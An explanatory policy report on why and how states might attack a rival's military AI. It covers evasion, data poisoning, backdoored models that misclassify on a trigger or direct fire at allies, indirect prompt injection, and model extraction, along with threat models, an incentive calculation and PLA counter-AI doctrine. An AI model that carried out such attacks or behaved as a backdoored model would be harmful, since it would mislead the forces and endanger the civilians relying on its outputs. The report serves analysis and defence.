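# State attacks on military AI: incentives and threat model

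## Military AI and the ways it can be attacked

A state attack on military AI is an attempt by one government to deceive, corrupt, copy or disable the machine-learning systems of another government's armed forces. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which software learns patterns from examples, rather than following rules written by people as older programs did. Attacks range from covering a tank with netting to tampering with the images a model learns from. All of these are forms of counter-AI, which includes any physical, electronic or digital measure a military uses to defeat an opponent's AI.

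### What armed forces use machine learning for

The term "military AI" covers systems with little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that people debating military AI should stop using the term because objections to one type of system often don't apply to another. Similarly, an attack that blinds a drone may have no effect on a chatbot.

Armies adopted image recognition because they were filming far more than anyone could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that some American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. A computer-vision model now checks the images first and marks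 each possible target with a yellow box on the analyst's screen, and the analyst accepts or rejects the label.

Drones can use similar models for guidance. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile targeting", in which software guides the final approach of a weapon that has lost contact with its operator or has only limited autonomy. No one can then overrule a wrong label, so an enemy has more reason to fool a recognition model aboard a drone than the same model used by an analyst.

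A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends actions to a commander. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of these systems: taking in data of every kind, generating information suited to each user's job, letting users build their own displays, automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, sharing one body of knowledge among many people, and connecting to the systems a force already has. Ukraine has Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with them. Most of the public detail is about Maven, an American system.

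The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir replaced it. Strictly, "Maven" refers to the whole programme, including models that recognise targets. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays their detections alongside intelligence reports, maps and radar. In 2024 the platform drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, according to a book on the project cited by CSIS. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a detected target, compares the weapons in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one interface.

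Use of Maven grew quickly in 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September. At the same event, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. In October the Marine Corps announced access for all its commands, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. An older, often repeated figure is that 20 people with Maven did targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is weaker evidence because it compares an exercise with a war. The other figures show how much now passes through one platform, but they come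 from officials who run or promote the system, and they measure use and speed rather than the share of labels that were right.

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have reached even more people. At the start of September 2026 the Pentagon opened versions of ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers through its portal GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month a senior official said the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Such models draft reports and briefings. Maven also uses them, and Anthropic's Claude supplied its language functions when CSIS described the system. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Stanley (2026)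 describes a policy of customising commercial models with the department's own data. Part of a military model's development therefore happens inside a private company, before any soldier sees it.

### From data to decision

Building a model to recognise armoured vehicles in drone video, for example, would start with data collection. Engineers would gather frames from past flights, and people would label what each frame shows, such as a tank, a lorry, a tractor or an empty road.

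The next step is training, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Models have anywhere from a few weights to hundreds of billions. The model takes in a frame as a grid of numbers and uses the weights to calculate a score for "armoured vehicle". The training program repeatedly compares the score with the human label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, if *x* is a frame, *y* its label and *w* the weights, training searches for the *w* that minimises the average of *L*(*w*; *x*, *y*), where *L*, the loss, measures how wrong the answer is. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a CSET primer for policymakers, stresses that nothing in this procedure separates the patterns its designers want from accidental ones. If most of the tanks in the footage stood on mud, the model learns to treat mud as evidence of a tank.

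In deployment, the finished weights run on a server or aboard the drone. The model takes in new video and outputs a box on the screen with a confidence score. This output goes to another program, a person, or both, and may lead to a strike. Engineers can later retrain the model on fresh footage from the front, or freeze it. Retraining can expose the model to newly corrupted data. Freezing prevents this, Lohn notes, but an attacker who has found a weakness in a frozen model can keep using it.

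### What an attack damages

Lohn classifies attacks by the kind of harm they do, using a scheme from computer security. Attacks on integrity cause the model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality make it leak information, and attacks on availability slow it down or stop it.

An evasion attack damages integrity by changing a trained model's input so that it gives a wrong answer. The crew of a tank might drape it, paint it or weld a frame over the turret so that the model classifies it as a lorry or fails to detect it. Some evasion is guesswork, but an attacker can also compute an adversarial example, an input made to defeat a particular model or a similar one. Whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for a small change *δ* to the picture that raises the loss, *L*(*w*; *x* + *δ*, *y*), while limiting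 the size of *δ* so that a person doesn't notice it. Lohn did this to a photograph of a university building. A common image classifier had labelled the original a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence. It labelled the altered version a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a human eye.

A tank crew cannot edit pixels, so its pattern has to work on a real surface, from different distances and angles and in changing light. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats this harder problem separately, as physically realisable attacks. The taxonomy also gives a reason not to focus too much on computed attacks. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had classed as doubtful and found 100 attempts at evasion. In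 most of these, it had been enough to crop, mask or blur the images.

The counterpart of the painted tank for a language model is what Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a document that the model will later read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. If a system reads millions of pages a day for intelligence work, an enemy presumably wrote some of them.

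Data poisoning happens earlier, during data collection or an update, and corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false. A crude method is to break into the store of training footage and relabel tanks as tractors. A subtler one, which Lohn calls creating false precedent, doesn't require tampering with the store. If the armoured-vehicle model keeps learning from new footage of the front, an enemy could drive harmless lorries under a distinctive canvas frame past the drones for weeks, until the model associates the frame with lorries, and then put the frame on a tank. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is much harder to find than poisoning that makes the model less accurate overall, which tends to show up in ordinary accuracy tests.

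A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The armoured-vehicle model might perform perfectly until it is shown a tank with a certain orange panel on the turret, and then label the tank a civilian truck. Testing will not reveal the fault unless a tester includes that panel. The attacker usually has to act twice, first altering the training data and later placing the trigger in front of the camera. Someone who controls the training code, or who trains the model for the army, can also use that access to plant a backdoor. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system like Maven could behave normally in testing and then, under set conditions, direct fire at allied forces. Their evidence comes from experiments on commercial models, and they claim only that the fault could plausibly carry over to military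 systems.

Confidentiality attacks exploit a model's outputs. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the outputs. With enough pairs of frames and outputs, an attacker can closely imitate the armoured-vehicle model, study the copy and design camouflage against it. Model inversion recovers information about the training data. Lohn compares it to a police sketch artist's work. The attacker starts from a random image and keeps small changes that raise the model's confidence that the image shows, for example, a particular type of missile launcher, until the launcher is recognisable. A related method, membership inference, tests whether a given picture was in the training set, relying on models often being overconfident about examples they were trained on. An intelligence service could use the results to learn which of its own vehicles the other side has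 photographed.

Researchers have studied loss of availability least. Their main example is the energy-latency attack, an input that forces a model to use far more time and power than usual. On a small drone, this could delay the model's identification of a tank until the tank has gone. Poisoning can also damage a model so badly that its owners stop using it. The category is much wider in war than in the technical literature, because an army can also jam the data link, cut the electricity or hit the data centre with a missile.

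Lohn's scheme classifies harms, and a single method can cause more than one kind. Extraction in particular is seldom the attacker's final goal, because a copied model makes nearly every other attack easier.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the target model, including its design, training data and weights. A black-box attack is made with no such knowledge, although the attacker may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the design but not the weights. Researchers study white-box attacks largely to establish the worst case, but they are also plausible in war, because the enemy can recover a crashed drone with the model on board.

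An attacker with no wreck to examine can rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. The attacker trains a substitute, such as a tank recogniser made from its own footage, and computes a pattern that defeats it. That pattern often defeats the real model too. Several studies that Vassilev and colleagues review suggest that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Lohn explains that without the target model, it is easier to cause some error than to cause a chosen one. Any error will do for an army that wants to hide its tanks, but an army that wants the enemy's model to classify a school bus as a tank needs to know much more about that model.

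Much civilian research on black-box attacks assumes query access, meaning that the attacker can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. That assumption fits GenAI.mil poorly. It fits a drone over a battlefield even less well, because a tank commander can tell how an enemy drone's model labelled a vehicle mainly by whether the vehicle is hit.

These distinctions belong in a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and of their goals, knowledge, access and resources. Vassilev and colleagues use the first three to classify attacks. For states, it makes sense to add resources, meaning the money, time and specialists behind an attempt. Two enemies of the same model for detecting armoured vehicles can differ on all four. A battalion that must cross a valley next week wants its tanks to go undetected, knows little about the model, can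 alter only its own vehicles, and has paint and netting. An intelligence service might want the model to fail on the first day of a war three years away. It could have design documents from a spy, access to the contractor that labels the footage, and a staff of engineers. Securing the contractor's data would not stop the battalion from hiding its tanks.

| Attack | Where it enters | What it damages | What the attacker must reach |
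|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs | Integrity | The scene in front of the sensor |
| Data poisoning | Data collection, updates | Integrity, sometimes availability | Some of the training footage or its labels |
| Backdoor | Data collection or training, then inputs | Integrity | Training data or code, and later the scene |
| Model extraction | Outputs | Confidentiality | Many answers from the model |
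| Model inversion | Outputs | Confidentiality | Answers, usually with confidence scores |
| Energy-latency attack | Inputs | Availability | Whatever feeds the model |

### How this differs from ordinary hacking

Ordinary hacking exploits a software mistake to break into someone else's computer. A crew that paints its tank to fool a drone's model doesn't need to break in. The drone's own camera delivers the painted pattern to the model, and nothing unusual appears in the defender's network logs. An attacker can also poison a model without breaking in, for example by altering public data that developers later download as a starting point.

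AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A software company can fix a flaw by rewriting the faulty lines of code, but when a model mistakes a tank for a lorry, the weakness is spread across its weights. Retraining takes more resources than finding the next attack, and in 2020 Lohn likened the problem to flaws in hardware, which are notoriously hard to fix. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still considered it an open problem to build a model that resists evasion and stays accurate. Adversarial training, one of the more resilient defences they found, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

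Conventional intrusion is still useful. Lohn suggests that an attacker who wants to deceive a spy drone might break into the company that designs it and steal the model, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one.

Fooling a model also may not fool the army that uses it, because the model can be one component among several. Sensor fusion combines several kinds of sensor so that fooling one is not enough. Paint that defeats a video camera, for example, does not cool a tank's engine or shrink its radar echo. A person can also look at the picture, but the value of that check depends on what the person is shown. In a scenario that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, the analyst receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and an estimate of civilian harm, which software has already assembled from intercepted calls, satellite images and social media. They warn that operators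 tend to over-trust such output and verify less of it when one recommendation bundles several steps of analysis. By that stage, a single wrong label may look like something several sources agree on.

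## Strategic reasoning: what a state gains and risks by attacking a rival's AI

An attack on a rival's AI uses up people, money and secrets that a state could use elsewhere. The argument that states have a strong incentive to attack anyway rests on five claims: the rival depends on the system, many of its platforms share one model, the attack costs far less than the force it weakens, the victim may mistake the damage for a malfunction, and a stolen model is useful in itself. Each claim holds in some cases and fails in others.

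### The case for attacking

A state gains little by attacking an AI system that its rival doesn't rely on. Maven has 100,000 users, which suggests reliance, but the gain depends on how well the force fights when the system stops. A headquarters that still practises with maps and radio might lose a few hours, while one that has reassigned the analysts who used to watch drone footage could lose sight of the enemy altogether. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, expects interference to affect the alliance's ability to see, decide and act once AI becomes critical to its operations. She thinks an enemy is comparatively unlikely to interfere with a model that predicts when machines need maintenance.

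*AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that data centres serving military AI will become targets, just as airfields, missile silos and their support facilities were on planners' target lists during the Cold War. An enemy could hit them with missiles, hack them, interfere with their supplies, or stir up local anger against the power and water projects they need. The experts Kunertova consulted, however, judged computing power the least vulnerable component of military AI and people the most vulnerable, because an enemy can trick people into giving up passwords and because people lose skills as they hand tasks to machines. Both views can be right, since a data centre may be a valuable target and still be hard to damage.

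The claim about shared models is the one most specific to AI. If 200 drones carry the same weights, a pattern that hides a tank from one will probably hide it from the rest at similar heights and angles. An obvious defence is to vary the models, and *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) proposed generating differently structured networks for the same task so that an enemy could not predict them. However, an attack on one model often works on others trained for the same job. Variety can also weaken the individual models. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that dividing the training data among several models left each one easier to fool. The attacker's gain therefore depends on how many drones one attack works on, which may be more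 than the number carrying identical software and may be fewer than the whole fleet.

Saltini (2024) argues in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training one. She expects this to attract weaker states as well as strong ones. North Korea, for instance, is pursuing AI with possible military uses. Sanctions make a strong programme difficult in the near term, but the country already has active hackers. A state with little military AI also has little to fear from retaliation in kind.

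Paint is cheap, but learning enough about the target model to know what to paint may be expensive. Kunertova notes that cyberattacks on military AI require intelligence work beforehand to find the right datasets and processing centres. According to Zhang and colleagues, the knowledge required is a main reason why attacks designed to hide objects threaten American forces less than academic research implies. An estimate of an attack's cost should also include the attempts that fail before one succeeds.

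Models often fail without any help from an enemy, so an attack can pass for an ordinary fault. If a model that has found tanks reliably for months starts to miss them, its owners may suspect mud, a new camera or a bad update. This makes the attacker less likely to be blamed and delays the repair. The confusion is most useful for poisoning, backdoors and quiet intrusions in peacetime. It is of little use to a crew that welds a strange frame onto its tank during a war, when everyone knows who the enemy is. It can also hurt the attacker, because a government that cannot tell an attack from a fault may blame a rival for a fault, and a state known for such attacks is the natural suspect.

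Theft differs from the other motives because the thief can gain without disrupting any missions. A stolen model may save the thief research, and Saltini expects greater knowledge of a model to lead to further ways of exploiting it. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warn in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that data extracted from a model could help an enemy locate important facilities and people. Kunertova's experts considered four actions against military AI most likely: espionage in suppliers' laboratories, blinding surveillance sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, and cutting undersea cables.

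A state with good models of its own gains little from stealing a customised commercial one, although the military data used to customise it could still be valuable. It is also uncertain how much a stolen model would help with later attacks, since in a RAND test on a simple image classifier an attacker with no knowledge of the model did nearly as much damage as one with full knowledge. Sabotage can also interfere with theft. An intelligence service that stays quiet inside a contractor's network can keep collecting information for years, but it risks losing that access if it starts altering the training data.

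### A toy model of the incentive

A simple inequality shows how these claims combine. It is illustrative, and none of the numbers below is an estimate of a real system. An attack pays when

*p* × *V* × *n* × *t* > *C* + *q* × *L*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the attack works, *V* is the value to the attacker of each spoiled mission, *n* is the number of platforms sharing the model, and *t* is the number of missions each platform flies before the defender fixes the flaw. On the right, *C* is the cost of preparing and carrying out the attack, *q* is the chance that the victim blames the attacker, and *L* is the attacker's loss from retaliation if blamed. The unit of value is one ordinary spoiled mission, so *V* starts at 1.

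Suppose an attack has a 30 per cent chance of working against 200 drones, each of which flies two missions before a fix. The expected gain is 0.3 × 1 × 200 × 2 = 120. If the attack costs 50 and carries a 20 per cent chance of retaliation costing 100, the expected cost is 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 70. The expected gain exceeds the expected cost, so the attack is worthwhile. Changing one or two numbers at a time gives the following results.

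| Case | Changed values | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | none | 120 | 70 | Yes |
| Quick fix | *t* = 0.5 | 30 | 70 | No |
| Varied models | *n* = 20 | 12 | 70 | No |
| Quick fix, no chance of blame | *t* = 0.5, *q* = 0 | 30 | 50 | No |
| Quick fix, decisive day | *t* = 0.5, *V* = 5 | 150 | 70 | Yes |
| Varied models, decisive day | *n* = 20, *V* = 5 | 60 | 70 | No |

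With the starting values, a defender can remove the incentive to attack by fixing the flaw within about 1.2 missions or by ensuring that one attack works on fewer than 117 drones. Deniability matters less than it might seem, since the chance of blame would have to rise from 20 to 70 per cent before the attack stopped being worthwhile. When repairs are quick, the attack is not worthwhile even with perfect deniability.

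This conclusion is weaker when an attack is timed for a decisive day. If the spoiled missions fall in the opening hours of an invasion and each is worth five ordinary ones, the attack is worthwhile even if the defender fixes the AI quickly, because the attacker needs it to fail only briefly. Using varied systems is a slightly better defence than a quick fix in these cases, but only if the attack fails on nine-tenths of the fleet.

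The expected value also doesn't show how much the outcomes vary. When every drone runs the same model, the attack tends to work on all of them or on none. The expected gain of 120 spoiled missions comes from a 30 per cent chance of spoiling 400 and a 70 per cent chance of spoiling none. An intelligence service that runs many operations can accept those odds, but a general who would lose a tank division if the pattern failed probably cannot.

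### Why a state might hold back

A state can lose an exploit by using it. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can use an adversarial example only once if the defender discovers it, because engineers can easily train a model against a specific example. Hacking has a similar problem. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists short-lived capabilities with hard-to-predict effects among the features of cyber conflict.

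An attack today therefore gives up the chance to attack later, which the toy model omits. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a war next year in which each spoiled mission would be worth five. Saving the exploit for that war has an expected gain of 0.25 × 0.3 × 5 × 200 × 2 = 150 before costs, compared with 120 for using it now. Waiting looks better, unless the rival is likely to retrain the model in the meantime. If there is an even chance that retraining closes the flaw, the expected gain from waiting falls to 75, and attacking now is better. Frequent model updates thus make exploits less valuable to hoard, but may also give states that hold them a reason to use them sooner.

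An attack can still benefit the attacker after the defender discovers it. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses decoys to trigger so many false alarms that human reviewers cannot keep up, until the defender has to ignore the AI system. Such an attacker doesn't mind if the defender notices. Soldiers may also keep distrusting a model after engineers repair it.

Damage that a victim can mistake for a malfunction is also hard for the attacker to confirm. A state that poisoned a dataset two years ago may not know whether the contractor used the data or whether later training removed the effect. Kunertova points out that the effects of cyberattacks on AI can be difficult to assess in real time. This matters most for combined operations. A commander who cannot tell whether the enemy's drones are blind has to plan as if they can see, and bring the smoke, artillery and air defence that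 the attack was supposed to make unnecessary.

Past hacking gives this doubt some support. Sulmeyer (2026) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. In the toy model, that would lower *C* and perhaps raise *p*. AI would help less with confirmation, since even an expert attacker cannot read the output of a drone that has no outside connection.

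Perhaps the most damaging objection is that other methods do the same job for less money. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods not aimed at AI are often cheaper, more practical and more effective, and in their speech tests simple changes to the signal beat a computed attack. Kunertova lists nets, guns and cheap interceptors among the ways to stop small autonomous drones, and these work whatever model the drone carries. High-power microwaves can disable the electronics of a whole swarm, although they need a lot of power and have limited range.

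A state should attack the model only if it expects a larger net gain than any alternative would bring, so a positive net gain is not enough. In the starting case, the attack yields a net gain of 50. Suppose jamming would spoil the equivalent of 90 missions instead of 120, but would cost 10 instead of 50, with the same expected loss of 20 from retaliation. Its net gain would be 90 − 10 − 20 = 60, so the state should jam.

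This objection weakens as drones become more independent. Kunertova notes that jamming between platforms works only if the platforms communicate. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, and recognises its target by itself, gives a jammer much less to disrupt. The enemy must then shoot it down, damage its electronics, or deceive its sensors and the model that interprets their data.

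### Radar, jamming and the speed of repair

The history of electronic warfare suggests how such a contest might go. Zhang and colleagues recall that in the Second World War, the Allied and Axis powers rapidly developed radio and radar systems along with devices to defeat them. Armed forces kept fielding equipment they knew an enemy could counter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice when the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it, and issue a replacement.

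They then estimate the corresponding times for AI. Developing a software patch or new tactics would take days to weeks, installing the update might take hours, and retraining personnel would take weeks. They give no typical time for noticing the attack, because this depends on luck, how often people spot-check the model's output, and any statistical alarms.

In the toy model, these times set the value of *t*. A drone that flies once a day and waits a week for a patch has *t* = 7, which raises the attacker's expected gain to 420. The quick fix in the table takes only half a mission. A defender could come closer to that speed by withdrawing the model as soon as trouble appears and returning the work to human analysts until the patch is ready. That limits the number of bad decisions, but it gives the attacker part of what it wanted, because the defender must fight without its AI. Withdrawal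 harms the defender less the better its force has kept up its older methods.

The comparison with radar is imperfect because an operator whose screen fills with interference knows that something is wrong, while an analyst whose model has missed a tank sees the same result as if the road were empty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that defenders are at a disadvantage in detecting attacks that hide objects, because such attacks are meant to go unnoticed. Detecting this kind of attack could easily take longer than any other step.

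Zhang and colleagues' view that patching is easy is compatible with Lohn's warning that finding the next attack is easier still, because they are describing different tasks. Teaching a model to recognise one painted pattern is easy, but it doesn't protect against every pattern that an attacker could compute afterwards. If the attacker can produce a new pattern each week and the defender needs two weeks to patch each one, the defender will always be behind.

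Organisation may therefore matter as much as technology. After more than four years of war in Ukraine, Kasapoglu wrote for the Hudson Institute that Ukrainian drones have succeeded partly because of rapid cycles of adaptation, and that Western militaries have traditionally adapted slowly. An attacker could face very different values of *t* against two armies that use the same model.

### Retaliation and escalation

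The loss from retaliation is the hardest term to estimate, and most of the public evidence comes from hypothetical crises. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026), one of the few studies devoted to the subject, draws five findings from five scenarios involving attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. The UK Foreign Office commissioned the study from RAND Europe.

One finding is that vulnerable AI undermines the credibility of British defence among enemies and allies. RAND adds that perceived vulnerability can be enough to do this. A rival could therefore gain by revealing an exploit, or even by bluffing about one, whereas most of the incentive argument assumes that attackers want to stay hidden. RAND also finds that attacks on AI may shift the offence-defence balance towards offence. The decisive-day case suggests one reason, which is that an attacker can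 choose when the defender's surveillance fails and move its forces then.

It is hard to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction and to identify the attacker, which creates room for miscalculation and mistrust. As the necessary tools spread to groups outside government, the number of suspects grows. An attacking state is then less likely to be correctly blamed, but the victim's response is also harder to predict, since the victim may accuse the wrong government or treat an accident as the start of a war.

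Entanglement is the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces. RAND warns that an attack on conventional command and communications could hit nuclear command by accident. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that the United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of force, they write, might lead the victim to respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Analysts call this inadvertent escalation because the attacker did not expect its action to have that result.

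The toy model handles rare disasters of this kind poorly. Suppose retaliation usually inflicts a loss of 100 on the attacker but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing into a catastrophe that adds another 100,000. The expected loss from the attack rises from 70 to 90, which is still less than the expected gain. If the chance is one in two hundred, the expected loss rises to 170 and exceeds the gain. No one can measure such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so a cautious government might reasonably rule out targets near nuclear command without doing the calculation.

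The risk of escalation looks lower in the Atlantic Council's study. At a closed workshop in Washington, policy experts and scholars considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a fast, lethal swarm of AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. Diplomacy and electronic warfare tended to come first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They saw economic sanctions as a medium-term tool. They considered a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse the least probable and most escalatory response, and agreed that its use over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

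This ranking covers how NATO might respond to an attack made with AI, not how a state would respond to an attack on its own AI, so it cannot supply a value for *L*. Participants apparently saw electronic warfare as one of the safest options. This is the most relevant result here, because jamming or deceiving an incoming swarm is itself a form of counter-AI. Kunertova concludes that the choice of target, physical damage and casualties drive escalation, and that the involvement of AI does not do so by itself. She also cites war-game research in which attacks on large drones were less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. By this reasoning, blinding a surveillance drone would usually be a small provocation, while causing a model to direct fire at allied troops would be a very large one.

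In a table-top exercise, the organisers write a crisis and decide what the participants will know and which choices they will discuss. Some exercises use role play. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials acted as Cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. These sessions show the usual format, though they did not concern attacks on military AI. The Atlantic Council instead held two unclassified discussions with prepared prompts, under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard without revealing who said it.

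Such discussions are weak evidence of how governments behave. The participants face no casualties, no angry public and no real deadline. An expert who ranks diplomacy first may be recommending a sensible policy rather than predicting what a frightened leader would do. The experts in the Baltic exercise discussed NATO's options, so their answers are weak evidence of how Moscow or Beijing would choose. The exercise also used only one scenario, so it can't show whether the experts would have ranked the options differently if the swarm had killed hundreds of people. Kunertova writes that the workshop "confirmed" that military AI is not escalatory, but one discussion can't establish that. Similarly, RAND's scenarios can identify a plausible route to war but not how often states would follow it. Both studies are more useful for finding unanswered questions, such as who decides whether a failed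 model counts as an attack.

### Sabotaging AI before it is finished

A separate argument concerns AI projects still in development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They expect threatened states to sabotage such a project, and the prospect of sabotage to deter anyone from racing to build one. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction. Sabotage would escalate from espionage to covert tampering with weights or training data, then to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, missile strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. They add that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help to disguise sabotage. Critics doubt that the threat would deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025)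 argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the race itself creates these dangers, and that threats would still slow a determined rival by forcing it to spend on protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer to make a country's AI industry resilient enough to withstand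 attack. The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction, even if correct, depends on a rival's project threatening a state's survival. A model that spots tanks seldom does, so the case for attacking it has to rest on the smaller gains and risks of ordinary military competition.

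## What states write, teach and buy

Some Chinese military writers have concluded that an opponent's AI is worth attacking. On 20 May 2025, Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie published an article in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), about counter-AI operations. They expect opponents such as the United States to depend heavily on AI in future wars. Kang and Li therefore want the PLA to learn how to disrupt an enemy's algorithms as well as how to use its own, according to *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025).

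### Data, algorithms and computing power

Kang and Li divide the enemy's AI into three targets, which Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes. Attacks on data, which include both evasion and data poisoning, change what the enemy's sensors record or what its models learn. An army might use coatings and emitters to make a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signals resemble those of another type, and might also imitate that type's engine vibration. It might also slip corrupted examples into the enemy's data.

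Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logic tricks to exploit weak points in the model itself. One method disrupts "reward" signals, the scores from which some systems learn which actions are worth taking, so that the system makes fruitless searches. For instance, a drone that scores points for finding traces of vehicles might keep circling an empty wood if the enemy kept planting traces there.

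Attacks on computing power come in two forms. A "hard kill" destroys or disables data centres and communication links with missiles or cyberattacks. A "soft kill" floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, which ties up the enemy's computers and slows its decisions. Suppose a computer can check 1,000 sensor signals a minute and normally receives 600. If false emitters add 1,400 more, the computer can check only half of the total, so it misses half of the real signals. Destroying half the processors instead would do less harm, because the remaining 500 checks a minute would still cover five-sixths of the usual signals. That damage would last, however, while an overloaded computer recovers once the noise stops.

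Kang and Li think attacking all three targets at once is the most reliable approach. They have a point, because a defender's remedies each tend to fix only one kind of damage. Retraining can repair a poisoned model and a spare data centre can replace a bombed one, but neither remedy solves the other problem.

A 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One also cites, uses "soft kill" more broadly, to include data pollution, backdoor insertion, adversarial attacks and "reversal", which may mean model inversion. Civilian researchers study the same attacks, so the PLA evidently follows their work, but the study isn't evidence that anyone in the PLA has made such an attack succeed against a foreign military model. Other PLA analysts recommend probing how an enemy's algorithms reach decisions, scrambling the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvring in ways that the enemy's models were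 not trained on, which needs no special equipment.

The idea is older than Kang and Li's article. A writer in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still fragile when fed poisoned data, and remarked that intruding into a potential enemy's systems was normal. Another writer in PLA Daily (2021) compared the problem to the Allied deception before the Normandy landings. By this account, the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there, so that the German command would draw the wrong conclusion from its own data. The writer predicted that such deception would spread from people to machines, and urged officers to check their data repeatedly.

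Chinese interest in countering military AI has continued. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a Chinese text on air warfare that combines hard kills against an enemy's smart weapons with soft kills by deepfakes, viruses and "algorithmic fog". Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a PLA Daily commentary urged the force to adopt AI faster and proposed "anti-AI" strategies to disrupt an opponent's kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Lyle Goldstein of Brown University, quoted in Defense Priorities' *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), thinks the PLA has been moving quickly in this direction. He describes two "wake-up calls": the war in Ukraine, and "hellscape", an American proposal to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if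 China invades.

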